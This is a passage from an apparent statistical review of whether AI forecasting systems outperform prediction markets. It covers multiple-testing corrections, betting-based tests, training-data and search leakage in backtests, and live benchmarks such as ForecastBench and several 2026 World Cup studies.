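With groups of ten questions and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 2.8, from 3,100 to about 8,700. Fan and colleagues' 1,551 contracts came from 45 storylines, or about 34 contracts each. With the same correlation, they would provide as much evidence as roughly 200 independent questions. The correlation is smaller if the AI's forecast is above the market price on some contracts in a group and below it on others.

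Asking the same questions every day is no substitute for asking more questions. Fan and colleagues scored 12,573 daily sets of market prices and estimated that they predicted when events would happen with 9% less error than assuming the same chance every day. To avoid treating related prices as independent evidence, they resampled whole storylines, which gave a margin of error from −7% to 26%. That range includes zero, so the prices may have added no information about timing.

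Ignoring these connections also produces false winners. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated traders with and without skill. False discoveries made up 0.4–0.6% of the accounts their test selected when it allowed for connected events, and 12.5–39.4% when it treated every event as separate.

Unequal stakes can have a similar effect on a trading record. Jia and Sun also tried copying successful Polymarket accounts with simulated money, and made $44 on 283 purchases. One purchase, on the cryptocurrency Ether, earned $56, and the other 282 together lost $12. The number of purchases is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the profit provides.

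### Many systems, many tests

If developers try 20 versions of a system and none has an edge, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% significance level, assuming their errors are unrelated. The versions may differ in model, prompt, subject or rules for leaving questions out. Readers usually see only the version that passed.

Leaderboards select for luck in the same way. Suppose 100 systems are all exactly as accurate as the market, differ from it by five points and answer 100 questions each. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will appear to beat the market by about 0.0125, five times the average gain from being right about every five-point mispricing.

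Contestants can also improve their chances of finishing first by taking risks. In simulated tournaments described in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the best performers were skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% at random. Lucky unskilled entrants came next. Skilled forecasters who reported their honest probabilities finished behind both.

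The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 systems, each would need a p-value below 0.0005. This makes even one false winner unlikely, but it misses many real ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false winners among the systems it selects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 100, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then selects every system up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. The result is reliable when the tests are independent or positively correlated. For other kinds of dependence, a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

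Any correction for multiple testing requires the researcher to know how many tests were run. A reader who doesn't know the number can still pick one system, ignore its past results and test it on new questions at the ordinary significance threshold.

### Testing by betting

Ordinary significance tests assume that the researcher fixes the number of questions in advance. AI evaluations often run for months with public results, and their organizers can stop or announce a win whenever the figures look good. Someone who applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points has nearly a one in five chance of a false positive, and with unlimited checking a false positive eventually becomes certain.

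Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, advocates a different kind of test. To challenge a set of probabilities, one bets against them with imaginary money and reports how many times the stake has multiplied. Under Kelly's rule, the AI's stake is multiplied by *p*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If the price is the true probability, the average multiple is

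*q* × *p*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = 1.

If prices are right, the AI can't expect to gain, whatever it forecasts. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, shows that a bettor who never goes into debt would also have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying her starting stake by 20. Suppose she starts with 1 and stops when she first reaches 20. Her expected wealth can't exceed 1, but it would if she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

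The evaluator can therefore check every day and stop at any time. The developers can replace the model halfway through, as long as they fix each bet before the outcome is known. If they want to open 20 accounts, they must divide the stake among them and report the total, not just the best account.

In the five-point example, an AI that is right takes about 600 questions on average to multiply its money by 20, though about a fifth would take nearly 900 or more. An overconfident AI could keep falling short of that multiple indefinitely, because Kelly's rule makes its bets too large. Smaller bets avoid this, and a bettor who doesn't know which size will work can divide the money among several.

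With Kelly stakes, the factor by which wealth grows is also how many times more probable the outcomes were under the AI's forecasts than under the market's prices. Multiplying the starting odds that the AI has an edge by this factor gives the updated odds. If 1 in 100 claimants has an edge, growing wealth to 20 times the starting amount raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a chance of 17%. Reaching 95% requires growth to about 1,900 times the starting amount, which takes about 1,500 questions in the same example.

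A large multiple is evidence only that some of the prices were not correct probabilities. On the regression line fitted to Kalshi prices, five-cent contracts win 3.4% of the time, and a bettor who knew only that would multiply her stake by 20 after about 1,000 of them. Letting the AI bet against recalibrated prices removes this explanation. Even then, leakage could have produced the result, and the imaginary bets paid no spread or fees. If the AI used stakes smaller than Kelly's, the multiple also doesn't show that it was more accurate than the market.

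### Price movement towards the forecast

Outcomes are noisy because an event with a 55% chance is still scored as 0 or 1. Prices move much less, so a researcher can learn sooner by checking whether the price later moves towards the AI's forecast. If someone buys a contract at 50 cents and it closes at 53, and the closing price is accurate, the purchase had an expected profit of three cents, whether or not the contract paid out. Sports bettors call this advantage over the closing price "closing-line value".

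Suppose the AI's forecast typically differs from the price by five points, and the price then moves two points towards the forecast on average, with random movements of about ten points. It would take about 200 independent questions to show that the price tends to move towards the AI's forecasts, compared with 780 for the profit test on outcomes.

Later prices tend to be more accurate. On 3,175 ForecastBench market questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of the 3% study, skilled traders' orders also predicted the next price changes and the final outcomes.

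But the closing price is an imperfect measure. In pari-mutuel betting, *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025) found that among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had shortened in the last minutes gave better returns. At the median odds, returns differed about 14 times as much with a 10% move in the last five minutes as with a 10% difference in the final odds. The final odds did not fully reflect the information in late bets. Movement towards an AI's forecast could therefore understate how good the forecast was.

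Other weaknesses make the AI look better than it is. Its own orders can move the price, as can those of people who copy it. When Jia and Sun simulated copying successful accounts, the simulated copier paid more than the original trader on 201 of 283 purchases, typically by one cent. In a thin market, the last trade may be out of date, so a forecast near the middle of the current bid and ask will seem to predict the next trade. Prices will also move toward the forecast of an AI that reads the news a minute before other traders, which shows speed more than judgment.

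Traders can also move towards a forecast and be wrong. On January 30, 2026, Polymarket's contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 traded near 60 cents. If an AI had given the strike a 5% chance then, traders would have moved almost all the way to its forecast by February 27, when the price reached seven cents, but the US struck Iran the next day.

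## Backtests on questions already resolved

Showing that an AI is more accurate than a market can take thousands of questions, which may take years to resolve. A backtest avoids the wait by using questions whose outcomes are already known, so a researcher can score thousands of forecasts at once. The researcher picks a past date, asks a model about events that were still undecided then, and compares the accuracy of its answers with that of the market prices on that date. The model may use only information that was public at the time.

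The comparison is fair only if the model has no information about the outcome that traders lacked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how such information leaks in through training data, search results and the choice of questions.

### Outcomes in the training data

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff, so a backtest should use only questions that resolved later. But the cutoffs developers state are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 for one version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. The model's release date is the firmest limit, because the model can't have been trained on text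 written after it.

Some researchers have tested models on older events and told them to ignore whatever they learned later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the instruction, the models scored far better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Both are far larger than a realistic edge over a market.

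Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not much harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past them, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions that postdated both models' training, the two scored about the same. Reading a model's written reasoning does not guard against this problem either. Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations, yet these models had the larger gap.

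### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, and researchers usually restrict the results by date to keep out pages that reveal the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the grading and sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

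Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and old articles carry links to new ones. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with at least one revealing page, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that stated or strongly hinted at the answer.

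Search results limited to old pages can leak later information even when the pages themselves contain none, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

The most reliable remedy is to save the search results while the questions are still open. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* every two days for 150 Polymarket and Kalshi questions, starting on September 14, 2026. Models later forecast from the saved results. When the researchers reran the searches with date filters after the markets had settled, the results practically stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

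### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. The backtest includes only resolved questions, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset had resolved early in this way.

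If a question about whether something will happen by 2036 has already resolved, the event has almost certainly happened. A model that leans towards "yes" on distant deadlines will therefore beat the old market price on such questions, even if the model never makes this inference and the price was right given what traders knew.

Writing questions from later news reports creates a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. One question was about a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

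### The claims of 2024

In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested their system on 177 Metaculus questions. It scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952, where lower is better. They had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's, and before that the system scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, reported that the result did not hold on other questions. Nikos Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch published a rebuttal of this and similar claims, and leakage was one of their main objections.

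### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025), from a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, reports a larger backtest that took more care over leakage. The system is built mainly on OpenAI's o3 model. Ten agents search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches and settles on one forecast. Because language models tend to answer too close to 50%, a formula then multiplies the forecast's logit by √3, which turns 70% into 81%.

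The main test used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. Each had at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market as of five dates, giving 1,610 questions. A second test used 76 market questions from ForecastBench, and a third used 64 live markets.

| | System | Price | Weighted average of the two | Weight on the system (95% interval) |
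|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |
| 64 live markets | 0.100 | 0.111 | – | – |

On the liquid markets, the system's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price on 77% of the questions, but its Brier score was worse because its misses were larger. The difference in Brier scores narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). That p-value comes from resampling individual questions as if they were independent, but each market appears five times. If the score gaps within a market had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,610 questions would provide about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the system's worse score could easily be due to chance.

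The weighted average is the more interesting result because it suggests that the system had information the price didn't reflect. But here too, with a correlation of 0.5, an interval computed by resampling individual questions would be too narrow, and a corrected interval would reach down to about zero.

Alur and colleagues also used the raw market price, although they had recalibrated their own system. If the true probabilities were only 85% as far from 50% as the prices were, correcting the prices would by itself improve the score by about 0.0045, nearly as much as adding the AI did. Picking markets by the date they resolved makes this pattern more likely, because it brings in events that traders had thought improbable but that happened well before their deadlines.

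The system's win on the 76 ForecastBench questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The system saw the market price on these questions, and it scored 0.085 without it. ForecastBench's "market" prices also do not all come from real-money trading. The sample is also small. Superforecasters beat the same prices by slightly more than the system did, and even that lead had a p-value of 0.07.

For the live check, the system forecast open markets between August 15 and 21, 2025, without seeing prices, and 64 of them closed by August 26. Nothing about the outcomes could have leaked. On 1,750 markets that were still open, its forecasts typically differed from the price by 23 points. If the same was true of the 64 that closed, then by MacKay's rule the standard error could be as high as 0.029, more than twice the lead of 0.011. Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the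 system's accuracy from the market's.

### How much leakage could explain

Alur and colleagues had a language model check 4,411 search responses for later information, and it flagged 236. They then checked 502 responses by hand, found that most of the flags were false alarms, and estimated that 1.65% of all responses leaked later information. The true rate may be higher, because the model had missed leaks in 9 of the 421 hand-checked responses that it passed. If it missed leaks at the same rate in all the responses it passed, about 3% of all responses would contain leaks.

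Removing every flagged response changed the system's ForecastBench score by only 0.0002, which suggests that the leaks the checker detected had little effect on the score. Undetected leaks could still have inflated it.

Leakage can make a forecaster appear to beat the market. With gpt-oss-120b in place of o3, a version of the system without the supervisor scored 0.108 on the 1,610 questions, better than the market price. But 17% of its searches returned leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and Alur and colleagues call the result a "mirage".

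It is possible to estimate how much leakage would produce the weight of 0.33. The scores imply that the system typically differed from the price by 21 points, a mean squared difference of 0.045. Suppose that it knew the outcome of a fraction *f* of the questions, and that its disagreements with the price on the rest were worthless. The formula for the best-fitting weight then gives

*f* × 0.111 ÷ 0.045 = 0.33,

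so *f* is about 13%. If leaks spread across questions as they did for gpt-oss-120b, a rate of 1.65% to 3% of responses would affect roughly 5% to 13% of the questions. Many leaks hint at the outcome without giving it away, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole weight, but it could explain a good part of it.

### Toss-ups and near-certainties

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, published in April 2026, tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets that resolved between October 2025 and January 2026. Each model forecast every market at five points in its life, from just after it opened to just before it closed, without seeing the price. The results are skill scores, 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the price's, so a positive number means that the model did better. These are the results with web search for five of the models:

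| Model | Price 40–60% | Price below 10% or above 90% | Just after opening | Just before closing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.30 | −0.69 | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.22 | −1.07 | +0.09 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.18 | −1.13 | +0.12 | −0.94 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.05 | −0.83 | −0.08 | −0.73 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.12 | −1.50 | −0.13 | −1.33 | −0.62 |

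Grok 4.1-fast, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.2 also beat the price on toss-ups, bringing the total to seven of the ten models. Intellect-3 and Trinity Large did not. All ten did worse than the price on near-certain markets and overall.

Claude's result on toss-ups is surprisingly good. At a price near 50%, the market's Brier score is about 0.25, so a skill score of +0.30 means an improvement of about 0.075. Even a forecaster who knew the true chances could gain that much only if the prices were typically wrong by 27 percentage points. Errors that large are hard to believe in busy markets, but half of these markets had less than $35,000 of trading in total, and much less just after opening.

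Prices in a new market may sit near 50 cents because few people have traded. Of the 150 markets, 73% resolved "no". If the toss-ups did so equally often, someone who answered 27% to all of them would have had a skill score of +0.21, about the same as GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues compared the models only with raw prices, so the toss-up results may be due in large part to the models giving "no" a higher probability than the price did. They also reported no confidence intervals.

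The models' searches relied on date filters, so leakage is another possible explanation. But it can't have been widespread, because a model that often found the answer would not have done so badly just before closing. Losses at that stage would be expected if traders had taken in more news than the models could find.

An AI might help when the market price is near a toss-up. When Claude differed from a toss-up price by more than 20 points, it was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 cases. When it differed that much from a near-certain price, it was closer in only 20% of 81 cases. A rule for when to trust the model based on the price would need to be tested on new markets, since the researchers found this pattern in the same data.

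### Models without search

Two other studies from 2026 avoided search leakage by not letting the models search. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) used 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the half that resolved after June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. The larger of two older Qwen models matched that baseline, and the smaller one did worse.

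The study did not compare the models with market prices, so it provides no evidence about whether an AI can beat a prediction market, despite its subtitle, *A Brier Score Analysis of Prediction Markets*. Its date boundary was also too early for three of the four Claude models, which had training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026. Opus 4.1, the only one with an earlier cutoff, had the best score, so there is little sign that the others benefited from leakage of answers into their training data.

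*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models with market prices on 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money exchange. On the first 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of ten larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference shrank to 8.9%, and Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage had therefore come from training data that contained the outcomes.

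Douven compared each model with the market price on the model's cutoff date, so that traders had no later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. This comparison included the questions with possible leakage, which should have favoured the models.

### What newer models have done

Systems from late 2026 come closer to the market. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. The leading agents were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market price, and the best three were slightly more accurate. Without search, every model was less accurate than the price.

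The models could read an archive of pages saved before July 1 and live web pages that a separate language model had screened. The screening model was not given the question, so it could not favour pages that pointed to the right answer. A stricter second check of 3,087 pages found 14 that disclosed later information but had passed the first check. In the runs that used only the live web, the screening covered about 130 pages per question for each model. At the same leak rate, that would be more than one leaking page for every two questions, though many would have been irrelevant to the question. With only 54 questions, a slight lead would mean little even without leakage.

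In ForecastGym, models read only search results saved before the outcome, and all of them were less accurate than the market. Tao and colleagues found that switching the search service could change a model's Brier score by 0.043, more than the difference between the models. Poor search results can therefore explain a model's loss to the market as much as poor judgment can.

### What a backtest can establish

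Leakage usually helps the model, so a loss to the market price in a backtest is more trustworthy than a win. A system that loses was probably less accurate than the market, at least with the search tools it had. Overly strict filters can hurt a model by hiding pages that a forecaster could have read at the time, but none of these studies suggests that this outweighs leakage.

A backtest can't establish that an AI is more accurate than a good market, because that would require much stricter control of leakage than anyone has achieved. On the liquid markets that Alur and colleagues used, the price had an average Brier score of 0.111. A system that knew the outcome of just 2.3% of the questions and copied the price on the rest would beat the price by 0.0025, the same gain as correcting a five-point error on every question. The audits so far can't rule out leakage at that level, and asking thousands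 more questions would only make the false edge look more certain.

The claim that a forecaster adds information to the market price is easier to support, because a forecaster with no skill would need access to many more outcomes to receive a large weight alongside the price. The 13% figure for the AIA Forecaster is high enough to make its result credible, though not secure. Researchers can strengthen such a result by using recalibrated prices, resampling whole markets, and repeating the backtest from several starting dates, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, so that one election or war does not decide it. Even then, the finding is provisional until the same system, unchanged, adds information on questions that are still open.

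## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

In a live test, the organisers record each forecast before the outcome is known, so the AI can't have already read the answer, a problem that spoils backtests. But in most live tests the AI either sees the market price or can look it up, so a good score may only mean that it copied the price. In the largest live test, hundreds of entries did worse than the price, though five recent entries in another test did slightly better.

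### How ForecastBench scores a forecast against the price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. It issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are generated by applying templates to public data, such as whether an inflation rate will rise. The other half come from two markets, Polymarket and the play-money exchange Manifold, and from two sites where people state probabilities instead of trading, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *ForecastBench* calls the questions from all four sources "market questions" and treats the crowd's forecast on the last two sites as a price.

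The organisers record each market price on the day they build the question set, usually ten days before forecasts are due. Entries on the "Tournament" leaderboard may use these prices and any tools, while entries on the "Baseline" leaderboard get neither. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains that the Tournament score uses the market's Brier score on each question to adjust for difficulty, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be ranked together.

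According to Dominus, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the price on the day forecasts are due. With the sign reversed, the result is the score gap. An entry that submitted the due-date price on every question would have a gap of exactly zero. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has displayed this result as a Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced. For market questions,

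index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* − score gap)),

where *C* is the market's average Brier score, 0.0769 in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score gap | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models, price not shown | about −0.158 | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | about −0.025 | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price shown | −0.008 | 70.9 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.017 | 75.6 |
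| Cassi, an AI system | +0.022 | 76.6 |

The gap is the better figure to quote, because the index changes when the pool of questions does. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though they made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. Newly resolved questions had raised *C* by 37%.

### What copying the price earns

An entry that only repeated the price it was shown would score 70.9. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. Checking the price again on the due date would add 1.3 points, because ten days of news make the price more accurate.

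ForecastBench's organisers ran the same models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt, which gave Dominus 2,916 matched pairs over 30 runs. Seeing the price raised the index by about 16 points in the median run. Without the price, the models scored barely above 50, the score for always answering 50%. Even when they saw the price, they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged as their forecast.

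Some models nearly copied the market prices in their prompts. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led the other AI models, including several newer ones, on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

When all entries answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and entries that copy the market can still rise to the top. Vaticinus gives an example from the July 2024 round in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. The price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. Fourteen of the top 15 configurations had seen the price, including the best of them, a version of GPT-4o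 that scored 0.100. Models scored better when they had seen the price, but their forecasts added almost no information to the price whether or not they had seen it.

The original rules rewarded copying the crowd even more directly. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe how forecasts on market questions were scored against the crowd's current forecast until the questions resolved. Dominus used only resolved questions.

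### The test of 527 entries

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym and published the code, tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by August 11, 2026. Dominus redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average score gap varied. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the due-date price and none was significantly better. Bastani and colleagues agree with the post about the role of the market's Brier score and the age of the prices shown. Dominus also calculated *C* from the published question data and got the value that the leaderboard figures imply.

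The 442 losses are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they look, because the due-date price reflects ten days of news that came after the price in the prompt. An entry that copied the prompt's price could count as significantly worse than the due-date price if it answered enough questions. But many entries lost by far more than the 0.008 that the extra news accounts for.

Before the correction, two entries beat the price. Cassi had a gap of +0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040 (p = 0.004). The superforecasters' median had a gap of +0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035 (p = 0.017). Both p-values appear to be one-sided, judging by the widths of the intervals. Dominus points out that about 90 entries did not clearly lose to the price. If none of these had an edge, about two would still be expected to beat the price by luck, the same number that did.

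Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can each be tested without a correction for multiple comparisons, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had named Cassi in July 2026, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* had replied on behalf of the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but it is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and most of the questions behind that ranking were presumably in Dominus's test as well. A p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests but not for 13, and Cassi was singled out from far more than 13 entries.

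The size of Cassi's lead also needs explaining. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability could gain 0.022 over the prices only if they were typically wrong by 15 percentage points. Errors that large are rare on near-certain questions, which make up about half of ForecastBench's market questions. If Cassi's questions were similar, the prices on the other half would have to be wrong by about 21 percentage points. Such large errors are hard to believe on a busy exchange, though less so with a small crowd on Manifold.

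Luck probably accounts for part of the lead, and copying from other markets could account for another part. A system that can search the web might find Polymarket's price or a bookmaker's odds for a question that ForecastBench took from Manifold, and beat Manifold's price by copying a more accurate forecast. Separate results for the Polymarket questions and a comparison with recalibrated prices would help to check this.

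The superforecasters' lead over the market comes from 57 questions in a single round, and its size depends on which date's market price is used. Dominus reports a Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market price on the due date. On nearly the same questions, Vaticinus reports 0.087 for the superforecasters and 0.131 for the market, probably because it used the older price that the superforecasters had been shown. If so, the choice of date accounts for more than half of the larger lead.

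### Four studies of the 2026 World Cup

The 2026 football World Cup had 104 matches whose results nobody could know in advance and whose odds many bettors had tried to correct. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI agents for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss about 24 hours before each match. The agents could search the web, and each could place an imaginary bet of up to $100. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.667.

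| | Brier score | Log loss (lower is better) | Amount staked | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Market odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – |
| $100 on every favourite | – | – | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

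None of the agents beat the market's Brier score, though Claude and Grok had a slightly better log loss. All four stayed close to the odds. Each agent's probabilities for the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92% of them. Gemini mentioned it in only 12%, followed it least closely and had the worst Brier score.

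A sample of 104 matches is too small to separate forecasts this similar. If an agent typically differs from the odds by four percentage points on each outcome, luck gives its average score gap over those matches a standard error of up to 0.008. Claude, Grok and GPT-5.5 trailed the market by 0.002 to 0.004, well within that range. Even an agent that was exactly right in every four-point disagreement would need about 2,200 matches, or about 21 World Cups, to show its advantage with 80% power.

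The betting results are no clearer. A flat bet on every favourite made more money than any agent, mainly because it staked more. Its return per dollar was about the same as Grok's. Favourites also did unusually well in this tournament. For example, those priced at around 62% won 78% of the time. With a 5% margin, blind bets on favourites should lose about 5%, and the average return on 104 such bets has a standard error of about eight points. The actual return was 10%, about two standard errors better than expected.

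Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the favourite was unprofitable. Three of the four agents lost between 12% and 24% on such bets, while Grok gained 33%, but on only five bets. But when favourites win more often than their odds imply, nearly anyone who backs outsiders will lose. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and its losses on those bets may reflect bad judgment or bad luck.

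The odds are also an imperfect benchmark for the 32 knockout matches, because Ding and colleagues used opening lines from sportsbook previews, while the agents made their forecasts a day before kick-off and may have read later news and odds. This should have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they failed to beat the market, but it would have cast doubt on a narrow win.

Two other groups counted correct predictions instead of scoring probabilities. For *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave six models a file on both teams and asked for their picks in the hours before each match. For *WorldCupArena*, a separate project, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems 24 hours before each match. Some systems received the same package of statistics, news and available odds, and the others searched for information themselves.

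| Study | Average AI | Best AI | Favourites according to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 67.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 63.9% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 65.6% | 70.7% | 68.3% (BetVictor), 65.4% (Polymarket) |

All three groups studied the same tournament, but the share of matches won by their market favourites ranged from 64.4% to 68.3%, or 67 to 71 matches out of 104. The odds came from different firms and different times, and in close matches a small change in the odds is enough to make the other team the favourite. In the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 picked two more winners than the market favourites in that study's odds. The same picks would have included two fewer winners than the favourites in the odds that Ding and colleagues used.

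Claude Opus 4.7 with web search scored the 70.7% in the last row, which also put it just ahead of a group of football fans at 69.7%. It was the best of 13 systems, and their average was no better than Polymarket's favourites. Wang, Gui and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the systems and the odds did not cover exactly the same matches or times. The published percentages fit 70 correct results out of 99 for Claude and 71 out of 104 for BetVictor. If those are the real counts, BetVictor's favourites were correct once more than Claude, and Claude's higher percentage depends on the five matches missing from its record.

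The models in the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues sided with the bookmaker's favourite in 86–90% of matches, so only ten to fifteen matches could show whether any of them was better or worse than the odds. When the researchers resampled the matches, the winning model kept first place only 54% of the time. The average accuracy of 8.3% in the semi-finals is one correct pick out of twelve, from six models predicting two matches. The researchers also found the models reluctant to predict draws, with each picking between 8 and 14 when 27 occurred, but a good forecaster should rarely pick a draw because it is seldom the most likely single result.

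A handicap bet gives the weaker side a head start, which the bookmaker sets so that either side is about equally likely to win the bet. This makes it harder to get right by copying the bookmaker's odds. Claude picked 58.7% of these bets correctly, and the six models averaged 54.5%. Always backing the favourite would have given 53.8%. Each model's figure has a standard error of about five points, so the best of six could easily reach 58.7% by luck.

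The fourth study, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), compared models with and without search and found that web access improved the average Brier score of seven models by 0.023. That is larger than the gap between the market and the worst agent in Ding and colleagues' test. Some of the improvement may have come from models reading the odds online.

### The 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket

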